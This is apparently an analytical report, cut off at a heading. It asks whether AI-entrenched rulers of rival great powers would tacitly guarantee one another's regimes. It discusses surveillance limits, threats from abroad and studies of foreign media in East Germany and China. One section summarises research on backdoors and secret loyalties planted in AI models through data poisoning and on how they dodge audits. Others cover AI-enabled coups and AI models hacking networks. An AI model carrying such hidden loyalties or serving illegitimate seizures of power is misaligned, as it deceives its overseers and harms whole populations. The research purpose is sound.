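# Whether AI-entrenched great powers would form a cartel guaranteeing one another's rulers

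## What would a cartel of entrenched rulers be?

A cartel of entrenched rulers is a hypothetical arrangement in which rival great powers guarantee one another's rulers while still competing over other things, such as territory, trade or technology. In economics, a cartel is a group of separate firms that agree to limit competition, usually to keep prices high. The rulers would agree to limit subversion, which is covert or indirect action, short of open war, by one state to weaken or replace another's rulers from within. An entrenched ruler is a ruler or ruling group that is very unlikely to be removed from inside the country. Rulers can become entrenched in many ways, but this report considers entrenchment through AI surveillance and automated force.

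No such cartel exists, and no ruler yet governs through an automated army, so the evidence is indirect and comes from theory, history and the conduct of present-day autocracies. Such a cartel would matter because a ruler whom his own people cannot remove might still fall to pressure from abroad. If all the foreign powers strong enough to apply that pressure agreed to leave him alone, one of the last ways to end the dictatorship would be gone.

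### How AI could entrench a ruler

Dictators depend on other people to read the files, make the arrests and, in the worst case, fire on a crowd, and any of these people can refuse. In February 1979 Iran's army declared itself neutral, and what remained of the Shah's government collapsed the same day. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow had tanks in the streets, but the commandos they counted on would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup was over in three days. Refusal also spreads, which is part of why regimes that look solid can collapse very quickly. A soldier who expects the rest of his unit to hold fire has little reason to shoot, since he may have to answer for it under the next government.

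AI could take over this work piece by piece. Surveillance is the furthest along. In January 2021, the economist Bryan Caplan judged on Econlib, an economics site, that facial recognition, ubiquitous cameras and AI together approximate constant surveillance. Office work comes next, with software that could sort reports, censor messages and pick out who should lose a job or a passport. Armed drones and robots would come last. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes systems replacing bureaucrats, officers and soldiers in parts of government where outsiders already see little. Its extreme case is a commander who seizes a country with military AI. A ruler might need only a small loyal guard with very good information, because it would know whom to arrest before a crowd formed.

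Machines need not be obedient. The American company Anthropic trains its Claude models on a long statement of intended values, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes its passage on power, under which the model should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. So the old safeguard, that enforcers might refuse orders, could survive in software. But whoever trains the system decides whether it does, and a ruler who controls the training would hardly leave that passage in. Forethought adds that an AI which faithfully serves the leader of a coup is a catastrophe even if it has not malfunctioned. With obedient machines, the ruler is exposed only to the few people who control them, rather than to many thousands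 of enforcers.

### Four levels of guarantee

A regime guarantee is a promise, open or tacit, to refrain from undermining another country's rulers or to help keep them in power. It can range from not funding their exiled opponents to sending an army to defend them. Guarantees can be divided into four levels, from the least to the most demanding for the guarantor.

1. Tacit restraint. Each government stops trying to topple the other because the other has stopped too. Nobody signs or announces anything, and either side can deny that an understanding exists.
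2. A pledge of non-interference. The governments declare that they will not fund, arm or broadcast on behalf of each other's opponents. A ruler who breaks the pledge now loses some credibility as well as the other side's restraint.
3. Active help with repression. One government supplies another with control technology, meaning tools for watching, censoring, predicting or coercing a population, or it hands over dissidents who have fled.
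4. Armed rescue. One government sends forces to save a foreign ruler from a revolt or a coup.

The closest precedent for the top level is the Holy Alliance of 1815, in which the monarchs of Russia, Austria and Prussia promised to aid one another. Its name came to stand for crushing revolutions abroad, as Austrian troops did in Naples in 1821.

None of these is the same as a non-aggression pact, which deals with armies crossing borders. A government can keep such a pact while funding the other side's underground press. Conversely, two governments could observe tacit restraint, or even a formal pledge of non-interference, and still fight over an island.

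Active help and armed rescue look more like a military alliance, since members would give one another weapons, money or troops. But an alliance protects a state against attack from outside, and its members usually fear the same outsider. When a group of colonels overthrew the government of Greece, a NATO member, in 1967, NATO did not restore it, and Greece remained a member. A regime guarantee would have covered that coup. The members of a cartel would also be one another's most dangerous rivals, which allies mostly are not.

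Each member of a cartel would keep its own forces and could leave, whereas a world government would put everyone under one authority. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a speculative note labelled work in progress, describes how that single authority might come about. If the first project to build AGI (AI about as capable as people across the board) quickly reached superintelligence, it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one power to dominate all the others. It might then disarm them without bloodshed. The note also suggests that several powers might survive, because countries that fall behind could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make advanced chips, until the leader shares its model. A cartel is plausible only if no power gains a decisive lead.

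### Orwell's three superstates

The oldest full picture of rival rulers keeping one another in power comes from George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Orwell had set out part of it in a newspaper article, *You and the Atom Bomb*, in October 1945. He expected two or three superstates to possess the new weapon before long, and thought they would most likely agree tacitly never to use it on each other and threaten only people unable to retaliate. He credited the map of three empires to the American writer James Burnham. He also argued that expensive, complex weapons such as tanks and bombers favour despotism, while cheap ones such as muskets give ordinary people a chance. If the same rule applied to AI, it would favour rulers for as long as only large states could build and run the systems that matter.

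Orwell (1949) developed the sketch into a working system in *1984*. The novel's hero reads about it in a forbidden book attributed to a dissident named Emmanuel Goldstein. A senior Party official later claims to have helped write the book, so the account may be false even within the story. It describes three superstates, Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia, that are permanently at war in shifting alliances, though no two together could conquer the third. They fight over the northern ice cap and a poor, crowded region between Tangier, Brazzaville, Darwin and Hong Kong, and never invade one another's heartlands.

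The three powers stopped using atomic weapons out of fear, without making or even hinting at an agreement. Hundreds of bombs fell in the 1950s, mainly on European Russia, Western Europe and North America, and convinced every ruling group that a few more would end organised society and its own power with it. All three powers still stockpile bombs for a decisive moment they believe will come.

The rulers keep their populations apart just as carefully. An ordinary citizen of Oceania meets no foreigners except prisoners of war and may not learn a foreign language, because he would find that foreigners are much like himself and that most of what he had heard about them was lies. The three societies are nearly identical, each a pyramid with a worshipped leader at the top. The rulers would gain nothing from conquest, and while the states stay in conflict they "prop one another up, like three sheaves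 of corn". The war uses up goods that might otherwise make people comfortable and therefore, on this theory, too intelligent to rule, and it keeps up a mood of fear and hatred. According to Orwell's text, an agreement to live in perpetual peace, with each state safe from attack within its borders, would have much the same effect.

Of the four levels above, this is only tacit restraint. No superstate lends another its police or sends troops to save another's leader. Their support for one another is a by-product of their hostility, and the rulers are only half aware of it, since every member of the ruling Inner Party also sincerely believes in final victory.

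The forbidden book also explains why such rulers would last. According to the book, a ruling group can fall in only four ways: it is conquered from outside, it governs so badly that the masses revolt, it lets a strong and discontented middle group arise, or it loses the will to rule. The superstates have removed the danger of conquest. Revolt is only a theoretical danger, because people with no standard of comparison never learn that they are oppressed. The remaining dangers are the emergence of able, ambitious, under-employed people and the growth of doubt within the ruling group.

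Orwell's superstates are better read as a model whose assumptions we can check than as a forecast. He probably did not mean to predict any of this. Caplan doubts that he did, and a reader of Caplan's Econlib series pointed to an essay on Burnham in which Orwell wrote that the Russian regime would destroy itself sooner or later.

### Caplan's objections

Caplan checked them passage by passage in early 2021. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 4*, he accepts that three evenly matched superstates might be unable to conquer one another. One reader objected that two blocs with 70 per cent of the world's strength between them ought to beat the third. Another answered that the weaker of the two victors would then face the stronger one alone, so it would change sides before the victory was complete. Even if that answer is right, it doesn't apply to a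 world with only two powers.

On Econlib, Caplan calls the halt to the atomic war the least plausible part of the scenario. He asks how leaders reckless enough to start such a war could be calculating enough to stop a few bombs short of ruin. The first leader to propose a ceasefire would probably look like a traitor. His colleagues would say that the enemy would take the offer for weakness, impose harsh terms and then cheat. "A few bombs from the end" is also not a focal point, an outcome that stands out so clearly that both sides settle on it without talking.

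This is a good objection to the novel but a much weaker one to the 1945 essay, where the powers hold back from the start and never have to stop halfway. It also assumes that fanatics are in charge, and Caplan himself doubts that they stay in charge. In the January 2021 Econlib post, he observes that the Bolsheviks' successors were markedly less ruthless than the founders, and that ambitious pragmatists rise by faking zeal. He estimates that these pragmatists outnumber true fanatics by at least ten to one. Such pragmatists seem well suited to a quiet bargain with a rival.

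Caplan also rejects the idea that poverty keeps such regimes in power. He argues that fear of vicious enemies abroad does. His example, in another Econlib instalment, is Stalin, who kept the Soviet people in constant dread of invasion because it justified repression at home. If Caplan is right, Orwell's claim that an agreed peace would serve as well as endless war looks doubtful. Rulers who need a foreign enemy would lose something by befriending him in public, so their guarantee would work best if they left it unspoken and kept insulting each other. One of Caplan's readers noted on Econlib that totalitarian regimes also make people fear internal enemies, so a ruler who lacked foreign enemies could perhaps use domestic ones instead.

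Caplan has a smaller complaint about Orwell's claim that the superstates avoid conquest partly because they could not absorb foreign populations. Oceania already spans the Americas and Eurasia runs from Portugal to Siberia, so both must have absorbed many foreign populations. Nuclear weapons are a simpler explanation. Caplan treats it as close to a law of modern politics that nobody invades a nuclear power, and cites North Korea. He also thinks that the ban on meeting foreigners reflects the leaders' paranoia more than any real danger. That seems right for three equally poor and equally unfree societies, since their citizens would find nothing to envy across the border.

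The historical record also fits the model badly. The Cold War had two main sides for most of its length, and they interfered in each other's camps. By Caplan's count on Econlib, the Soviet bloc gained about twenty-five countries between 1945 and 1989. Nuclear weapons stopped the great powers from invading each other, but the powers kept competing over who ruled everywhere else.

### Four conditions for a cartel

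Orwell's rulers can cooperate easily because none of them can win, everyone can see whether a bomb has fallen, and they give up nothing attainable by holding back. Real rulers would find cooperation harder. For a cartel to form and last, they must still fear something from abroad, have something to trade, be able to detect and punish cheating, and prefer the bargain to winning outright.

A ruler whom no foreigner could unseat would have no reason to offer anything in return for a guarantee. But a foreign government could use money, secrets or promises of support to worsen either of the two seemingly domestic dangers that remain in Orwell's scheme, ambitious insiders and doubt within the ruling group. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises Caplan's argument that free societies may be a danger merely by being visible.

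The obvious bargain is mutual non-interference, in which each ruler agrees not to subvert the other as long as the other does the same. This works only if both are capable of subversion. A ruler who lacked that ability would have to offer something else, perhaps technology for controlling a population, the return of exiles, or a concession unrelated to regime security.

Cheating would be much harder to detect than an atomic explosion, because subversion is covert by design. A ruler who finds a plot in his palace may not be able to tell whether foreigners paid for it, and suspicious rulers will tend to assume they did. The bargain therefore needs a way to trace interference to its source and a punishment severe enough to deter it without starting a war.

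Even a bargain that both sides can police will fail if one of them expects to win. Orwell's superstates keep stockpiling weapons for the decisive moment, and this is harmless only because they are permanently deadlocked. Rapid progress in AI could break such a deadlock. A ruler who expected a decisive lead within a few years would have little reason to guarantee another ruler's position. This would create a commitment problem, in which a bargain that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. His rival might decide to act before falling too far behind.

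## What could still bring down a ruler protected by AI?

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a study of how long institutions run by AI could last, lists four ways rulers have lost power: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology that changes people's values, and internal rebellion. The study assumes AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, which goes far beyond police cameras with facial recognition. It mainly covers what would be feasible and says little about how likely anyone is to try it. These assumptions are close to the best case for an entrenched ruler, so any danger that remains under them deserves to be taken seriously.

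### What AI would remove and what it would leave

AI would change the threat of internal rebellion more than any other threat to a ruler. Loyal machines would neither join a coup nor stand aside for one, and a government strong enough relative to its population would defeat rebels who had no inside help. Strikes would also be less effective. Oil workers helped bring down the Shah of Iran by stopping work in 1978, but strikers could not cut off a government's fuel if its own machines produced it. The remaining internal threat would come from the few people who control the machines.

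Ageing is harder to judge. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. That figure is for a world where coups and revolts also remove dictators, though. Rulers who had escaped those would mostly die in office, so an end to ageing would prolong their rule by much more. Medicine may or may not provide it in time. AI systems don't age, and copies of them could keep following a dead ruler's instructions, but somebody would still have to inherit the right to give new ones.

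New technology has often favoured new values, as when the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that technology would stop having this effect once people had invented all the major technologies, or earlier if one coalition were so dominant that no invention could help a weaker group overtake it. Neither condition holds for a ruler with great-power rivals. If he froze technology at home, his rivals would move ahead of him.

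Foreign intervention is the threat that a ruler's domestic use of AI reduces least. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because Germany lost the Second World War. Nuclear weapons make invasion much less likely today, but a foreign state can destabilise a government without invading, perhaps just by being visibly richer and freer. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that foreign intervention would stop being a threat if the world were unified, for instance under a world government.

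The study's strongest claim depends on that remedy. The claim is that an AI-based institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. The argument that nobody could overthrow it relies on uncontested dominance, which the ruler of one great power among several does not have. Rivalry also takes away some of his safeguards. A dominant institution could ban competing AI, which would leave it free to use slow and wasteful methods to make sure its own systems were loyal. A ruler in a race has to use whatever lets him keep up with his rivals. A cartel would bring him closer to the agreement that the claim requires, but still well short of it, because every member would keep its own forces.

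### Can surveillance find the plotters?

So far we have assumed that the ruler knows who is plotting against him. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that he can't reliably know this, however good the software. Any system that scores people for risk needs a cut-off. A low cut-off flags many harmless people, which makes them resentful and wastes the security services' time, while a high one misses real opponents. They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and it is especially severe because plotters are rare.

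Suppose 10,000 people in a country of 100 million are plotting, or one in 10,000, the rate in one of their own examples. A detector that catches 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 9,900 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. Only about 9 per cent of the people flagged would be plotters.

The government would not have to arrest all 110,000 people on the list. It could check them again using their messages, payments and movements, which AI could read cheaply. The table adds a second check of this kind, and a worse detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent.

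| Detector | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 9,900 | about 1,000,000 | about 1% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9,900 | about 100,000 | about 9% |
| The 0.1% detector, then a second check that catches 99% and wrongly flags 1% | about 9,800 | about 1,000 | about 91% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. This holds for a single test with fixed error rates, but more evidence about each person changes those rates. They consider having human analysts follow up on alerts, but expect the alerts to pile up faster than people can read them. AI analysts would remove much of that bottleneck.

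Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman go further and imagine a separate loyal AI watching each person all the time. They note that in 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain or more cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 100 million people around the clock would cost almost $9 trillion a year, but watching the 110,000 people on the list would cost less than $10 billion. The price of computing has fallen steeply in every recent decade.

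But the second check helps only if its mistakes are largely independent of the first one's. A man who looks like a plotter because he often phones a dissident brother will look like one again if both checks use his phone records. Two more of Anastasopoulos and Lian's objections apply even with better AI. People learn which signals the system looks for and stop sending them, and a trained foreign agent would be better at this than most. Officials and vendors distort the data to look competent. Even in the favourable case in the table, the two checks together miss about 200 plotters, which could be enough for a coup if they include the right people.

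So far, surveillance seems to help rulers without making them safe. In 2022, officials in China's Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. That November, protests against lockdowns broke out in several Chinese cities, and in December the government abruptly dropped most of its restrictions. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) report in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising. They add that control there still depends on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations.

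In Iran, AI cameras used to detect women without headscarves did not prevent a huge uprising in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the government's survival to extreme violence, which may have killed more than thirty thousand people.

Neither government fell, though, and both still needed people to do the repressing. A ruler with automated force could tolerate far more false alarms, because the innocent people he angered would have no way to remove him. He would worry more about the plotters his system missed, especially any with access to the machines.

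### Openings for a foreign state

A foreign government that wanted to remove such a ruler would have to target the machines or the people who run them, since protesters or mutinous soldiers would be of little use.

A foreign state could try to make the AI disloyal before the ruler used it. A model with a secret loyalty advances somebody's interests without its operators knowing. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar treat secret loyalties as one of the main ways a small group could use AI to seize power. They focus mostly on insiders, such as the heads of governments and AI companies, but a foreign state could use the same method. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, names a hostile state among the possible beneficiaries. It also mentions a model already in public use that regularly consulted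 one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, describes what such a fault might do in an army. An AI that analyses intelligence could overlook anything that incriminates the actor it favours. A backdoor, planted behaviour that stays dormant until some trigger appears, could make an AI agent refuse to carry out a strike. A ruler's security system with the first fault would work normally but would never report one particular circle of officers.

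Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rate states as the attackers most likely to tamper with AI in this way. Simple backdoors are already feasible. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It is harder to make a model loyal enough to scheme for its beneficiary in all sorts of situations. They judged that models could not yet sustain such a loyalty but might be able to soon.

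An inspector might not notice a secret loyalty in an AI model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of an open model to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views of that kind. The models did this in about 70 per cent of the conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 1 per cent of conversations about a different politician. Lamerton and Roger then questioned the models as an outside auditor would, using five techniques, and found nothing when the auditor did not know whom the loyalty served. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the highest success rate on any model was 17 per cent.

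Checking the training data worked much better. Another AI picked out planted examples even when they were a small share of the data, though it became less precise as that share fell. The experiment used small models, and its auditors did not study the models' inner workings, which a security service could also do.

A ruler knows who his rivals are and can test whether his AI is loyal to them. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties*, the existence of a specific beneficiary gives defenders a place to start. But a foreign state could make the system loyal to an obscure colonel whom the ruler would not think to test for. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reviews existing detection methods and finds that the inspector must already know what kind of behaviour to look for. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman rely heavily on testing to keep AI loyal, but they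 concede that a system could behave well except on inputs its testers cannot feasibly produce. They suggest closer supervision and tools for reading a system's internal computations, but neither is dependable yet.

Foreign suppliers are a risk because only someone who has a model's training data can check the model. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that a handful of firms, most prominently Nvidia, dominate advanced chips and that very few companies make the best models. Outsiders can download some models freely but can hardly audit them if the developer keeps the training process secret. A government that uses a foreign model to run its police therefore inherits whatever the developer, or the developer's government, put into it. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can also cut it off. The United States and China train their own leading models, so this danger is greatest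 for a great power that has fallen behind and for smaller states that depend on an ally's surveillance equipment. Chips are a more general weakness because few countries can make the best ones.

Hackers could also break into the networks that carry the ruler's orders, and AI became much better at this kind of work during 2026. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested how well OpenAI's model could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 39 per cent of hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but on none in the top category. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached its highest cyber danger level. That level is for models that can, for instance, find and exploit such flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

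In December the British government's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute had built a simulated company network with no deliberate way in and had its design reviewed for security. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

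A ruler's command network would probably be better defended than a company's and cut off from the internet. Isolation helps, but an isolated network can still be breached. Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, got into an isolated Iranian enrichment plant and damaged centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The ruler can also use AI to find and fix flaws in his own systems. That might protect him against a rival with equally good AI, but perhaps not against one whose models were a year ahead.

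Even if attackers broke in and disabled the ruler's drones for a day, he would fall only if somebody inside the country were ready to act that day.

That person would probably be one of the few who still have access. Banerjee and Aarne rate attacks by insiders, including people recruited by foreign intelligence, as moderately likely. They worry about executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access, and about junior engineers, who work directly on training and attract less attention.

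A ruler with 200 such people can watch them far more closely than he could watch an army. But a foreign intelligence service would also gain more by recruiting one of them than by bribing a colonel, who brings over only one regiment. An engineer who can change what the machines count as a lawful order might bring over all the machines. Some of the 200 would also maintain the software that watches them. The US National Security Agency specializes in surveillance, yet in 2013 it failed to stop Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator access, from copying a very large collection of its secrets and leaving the country with it.

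Control of the machines is least clear when the ruler dies. Machines that obey one man need some rule for whom to obey next, and several people may hold passwords or a plausible claim. After Stalin's death, his colleagues removed Lavrenty Beria, who ran the police, by getting army officers to arrest him in June 1953. Each man's strength depended on who would follow him. With automated forces, the outcome might depend on who reached the controls first, and a foreign state could help one claimant get in or keep another out.

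Great powers have exploited successions even after promising not to. The Habsburg emperor Charles VI spent years persuading other European rulers to accept his daughter Maria Theresa as his heir, and Prussia agreed. He died in October 1740, and Prussian troops invaded her province of Silesia that December.

A ruler could try to avoid the gap by leaving an AI in charge. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe storing a founder's goals in an AI mind that would judge new situations as the founder would have. The ruler would have to be very sure that no rival had tampered with it.

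### Could one breach take everything?

A foreign intelligence service could subvert thousands of copies of an AI model at once, rather than turning conscripts one by one. The copies share the same training, so a loyalty planted in the model is present in all of them. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this with a fictional case set in 2028, in which Chinese operatives tamper with a popular AI coding agent. For nine months it puts subtle flaws into new software across the American economy, and afterwards nobody can tell safe code from unsafe.

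Protections against accidents do little against a loyalty planted in the AI systems. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, proposes keeping copies of everything important in many places, so that no local disaster could destroy it. It also proposes deciding important questions by a majority vote of many AI systems, in case a few have drifted from their original goals. But the vote gives no protection if all the systems have the same planted loyalty. The paper names cybersecurity as its main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need, since some hacks might cause worldwide trouble only where power is very centralised.

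A sensible ruler would therefore split the apparatus, as dictators already do with people. Saddam Hussein kept a Republican Guard separate from Iraq's regular army. A ruler using AI could have separate teams train different models for the police, the army and the palace guard, each on different data. One breach would then be unlikely to give an attacker control of all of them. But the ruler would have more engineers for a foreign intelligence service to recruit, and he would have built forces that could fight one another after his death. The models might still share weaknesses if the teams used the same chips and much of the same public text.

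So an attacker could take a careless ruler's whole apparatus with one breach, but probably not a careful ruler's. Both would probably face fewer serious attempts than a ruler who depends on people, who has to worry about his own officers and subjects all the time. Most attempts against a ruler who depends on AI would need skills and money that only another great power's intelligence service is likely to have, so he would have good reason to want an understanding with the two or three governments that could make one.

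## Would free countries still threaten such a ruler by their example?

A free country can endanger a dictatorship without hacking or bribing anyone. When people elsewhere see that its citizens are richer or freer, some of them start to want the same. This is called a demonstration effect. Even if loyal machines leave a ruler's subjects no way to remove him, the people who run the machines, and whoever inherits them, can also see how the neighbours live, and they could dismantle the regime from the top.

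### Caplan's succession argument

Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, asks whether the worst dictatorships of the twentieth century were short-lived by nature or by luck. By totalitarian he means governments that set out to remake human nature and turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants. He had already posted the core of his answer on Econlib (2005). It goes roughly like this:

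1. Nazi Germany lost a war, but the Soviet and Chinese regimes changed course after a leader died. Stalin's successors killed far fewer people. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let most Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy.
2. A regime that avoids military defeat therefore lasts only as long as each new leader believes in it.
3. Future leaders lose that belief partly by seeing countries that are richer and freer than their own.
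4. The regime could stop them from travelling, studying abroad and reading foreign books, but it would then fall dangerously behind its rivals.
5. So while free rivals exist, the regime has to risk either its leaders' faith or its own strength. It would be safest if no free rival existed.

Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession, and the great political danger is movement towards world government. Orwell's superstates could seal themselves off with little disadvantage because they had no free rivals to keep up with. Law professor Ilya Somin builds on Caplan's argument on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, adding that free rivals can also overthrow a totalitarian regime by force and that people can flee to them. He also says a world government might help national governments form a different kind of cartel, in which they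 stop competing for businesses and skilled workers.

Caplan has also given explanations that depend much less on foreign examples. Caplan (2010) blamed the Soviet collapse on half-hearted communists like Mikhail Gorbachev, who would not kill enough people to stay in power. He thought Stalin would have murdered a few million, starting with active dissidents and ending with anyone who had ever visited the West. Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, part of his series on Orwell, argued that revolutions bring bloodthirsty believers to the top, while stable regimes attract cautious, slightly squeamish opportunists.

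If that is right, a regime's leaders would soften even in a world without free countries, and getting rid of those countries would protect a ruler less than the 2008 argument implies. Both explanations can be partly true, because opportunists who don't believe in the regime's ideology are probably easy to impress with a well-stocked shop.

### What did West German television do to East Germany?

Caplan's argument is about leaders, but most of the careful research is about ordinary people. East Germany is the best-studied case. Most East Germans could watch television in their own language from West Germany, which was richer and freer, but hills and distance blocked the signal in most of the Dresden district.

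*Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) used the poor reception of West German television in the Dresden district to estimate how watching it affected support for the East German regime. The data came from a survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, that an East German youth institute carried out between November 1988 and February 1989. In the Dresden district 64 per cent never watched West German television, compared with 2 per cent in the other districts. Kern and Hainmueller compared districts because comparing viewers with non-viewers would mislead, as people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch. In its simplest form, their method divides the gap in support for the regime between Dresden and the other districts by the gap in the share of people who watched. This gives the effect on people who watched only because they lived where the signal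 reached.

Watching West German television made the East Germans surveyed more favourable to the communist regime. After adjusting for age, sex, parents' occupations and other differences, Kern and Hainmueller found that agreement with three pro-regime statements was about 0.2 to 0.25 points higher among viewers on a four-point scale, a rise they put at 11 to 15 per cent. They think entertainment was the reason. Viewers were clearly happier with how they could spend their free time. They also felt slightly less attached to West Germany, though that result could be chance.

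People may lie in a dictatorship's surveys, but they are unlikely to apply to emigrate unless they want to leave, since applying could cost them their jobs. Between 1985 and 1988, counties in the Dresden district without West German television had 6.03 new exit visa applications per 1,000 residents a year, compared with 2.82 in counties with full or partial reception. In the town of Weissenberg, where residents had illegally put up a satellite dish, the mayor and local party officials begged the government to leave it alone, because people had become more content and had withdrawn all their visa applications. In August 1988 the country's leadership legalised almost all private dishes.

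Kern and Hainmueller's study is surprisingly strong evidence that foreign television can calm people down, but weaker evidence that free countries are harmless. Much of it depends on one district without reception, Dresden, and anything else unusual about Dresden could distort the results, although an earlier survey that used a different town without reception gave similar ones. More importantly, people in Dresden also had relatives in the West, letters and Western radio, so the study measures what television added for people who already knew about West Germany. It doesn't show how East Germans would have felt if there had been no West Germany. More than two and a half million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, which is stronger evidence of West Germany's pull than any survey from 1988.

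Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Holger Kern tested whether West German news still helped contented people organise once a crisis began. They found that access to West German television made no detectable difference to where protests happened, as they explain in Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015). They collected 2,734 protest events between September 1989 and March 1990, mainly from police and secret-police records. They estimated the television signal in each county from the terrain and the transmitters, and adjusted for more than 20 other differences between counties. Kern had reached the same answer in an earlier paper, which The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) describes.

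But a comparison between counties misses anything that affected the whole country. On the evening of 9 November 1989, West German news reported that the Berlin border was open before the guards had opened it. Crowds went to the crossings, and the guards let them through. The opening affected families in Dresden who had no West German channels as much as it affected anyone else.

Foreign television also seems to have worked differently once the regime was in trouble. Christian Gläßel and Katrin Paula (*Sometimes Less Is More*, AJPS, 2019) matched 17,551 ratings of East German state media from weekly surveys in 1989 with daily West German news coverage. Where people could receive West German channels and see what their own news left out, they turned strongly against the state's version. Disapproving of a news programme is far from revolt, but the finding suggests that the same channel can keep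 people quiet in calm years and expose the government's lies in a crisis.

In late 1988 East Germany's leaders seem to have feared the Soviet Union, their ally, more than the capitalist West. Three months after legalising satellite dishes for capitalist television, they stopped distributing *Sputnik*, a Soviet magazine. NZPA-Reuter's *Glasnost passing East Germany by* reported that they had taken a tough line on Soviet media because they feared how Gorbachev's policy of openness would affect their own people. Gorbachev was the leader of world communism, so he was much harder to dismiss than West German politicians, whom they could call capitalists.

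### What happens when students get an open internet?

The study closest to present conditions comes from Beijing. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang gave randomly chosen university students 18 months of free access to software that gets around China's internet censorship, and measured what the students read, believed and planned to do. The whole experiment involved 1,800 students, according to an earlier draft of the paper.

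Giving students in China access to software that bypasses internet censorship had almost no effect by itself. Nearly half of them never used it. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a research brief from Stanford, reports that fewer than 5 per cent of those who got no further encouragement used it to read foreign news.

Some students also received four months of newsletters about foreign websites, along with quizzes that offered small cash prizes and could be answered by reading the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. The time they spent on that site rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the prizes stopped. About 23 per cent of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. According to SCCEI, the exposed students trusted the Chinese government 21 per cent less than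 unexposed students did, and were 64 per cent more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. They were no more likely to plan to protest.

These results could reassure or worry a ruler. The news spread slowly. If a student read about a censored event, her roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that censorship could survive even if far more students had open access, but that if every student got both the access and the encouragement, enough would start reading for the whole student population to become informed. So censorship worked largely because people did not know what they were missing, and Yang told the American Economic Association (2019) that people need to be told where to look.

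Clumsy censorship can lead people to the information a government wants to hide. Chen and Yang cite work by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts on what happened when China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014. Many users got software to reach it again, and then looked at other blocked sites for the first time. But newspapers in free countries report at length on crime and unemployment there, and Chen and Yang also cite a study by Haifeng Huang and Yao-Yuan Yeh in which selected foreign articles about life abroad made Chinese readers more favourable to China, at least for a while.

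The students' plans probably matter more to an entrenched ruler than their opinions. He loses the skills of those who leave but has little else to fear from them. Those who come back, or who stay and rise, are a greater threat because Beijing's universities train many of the people who will later run the country.

### Did foreign examples change the people at the top?

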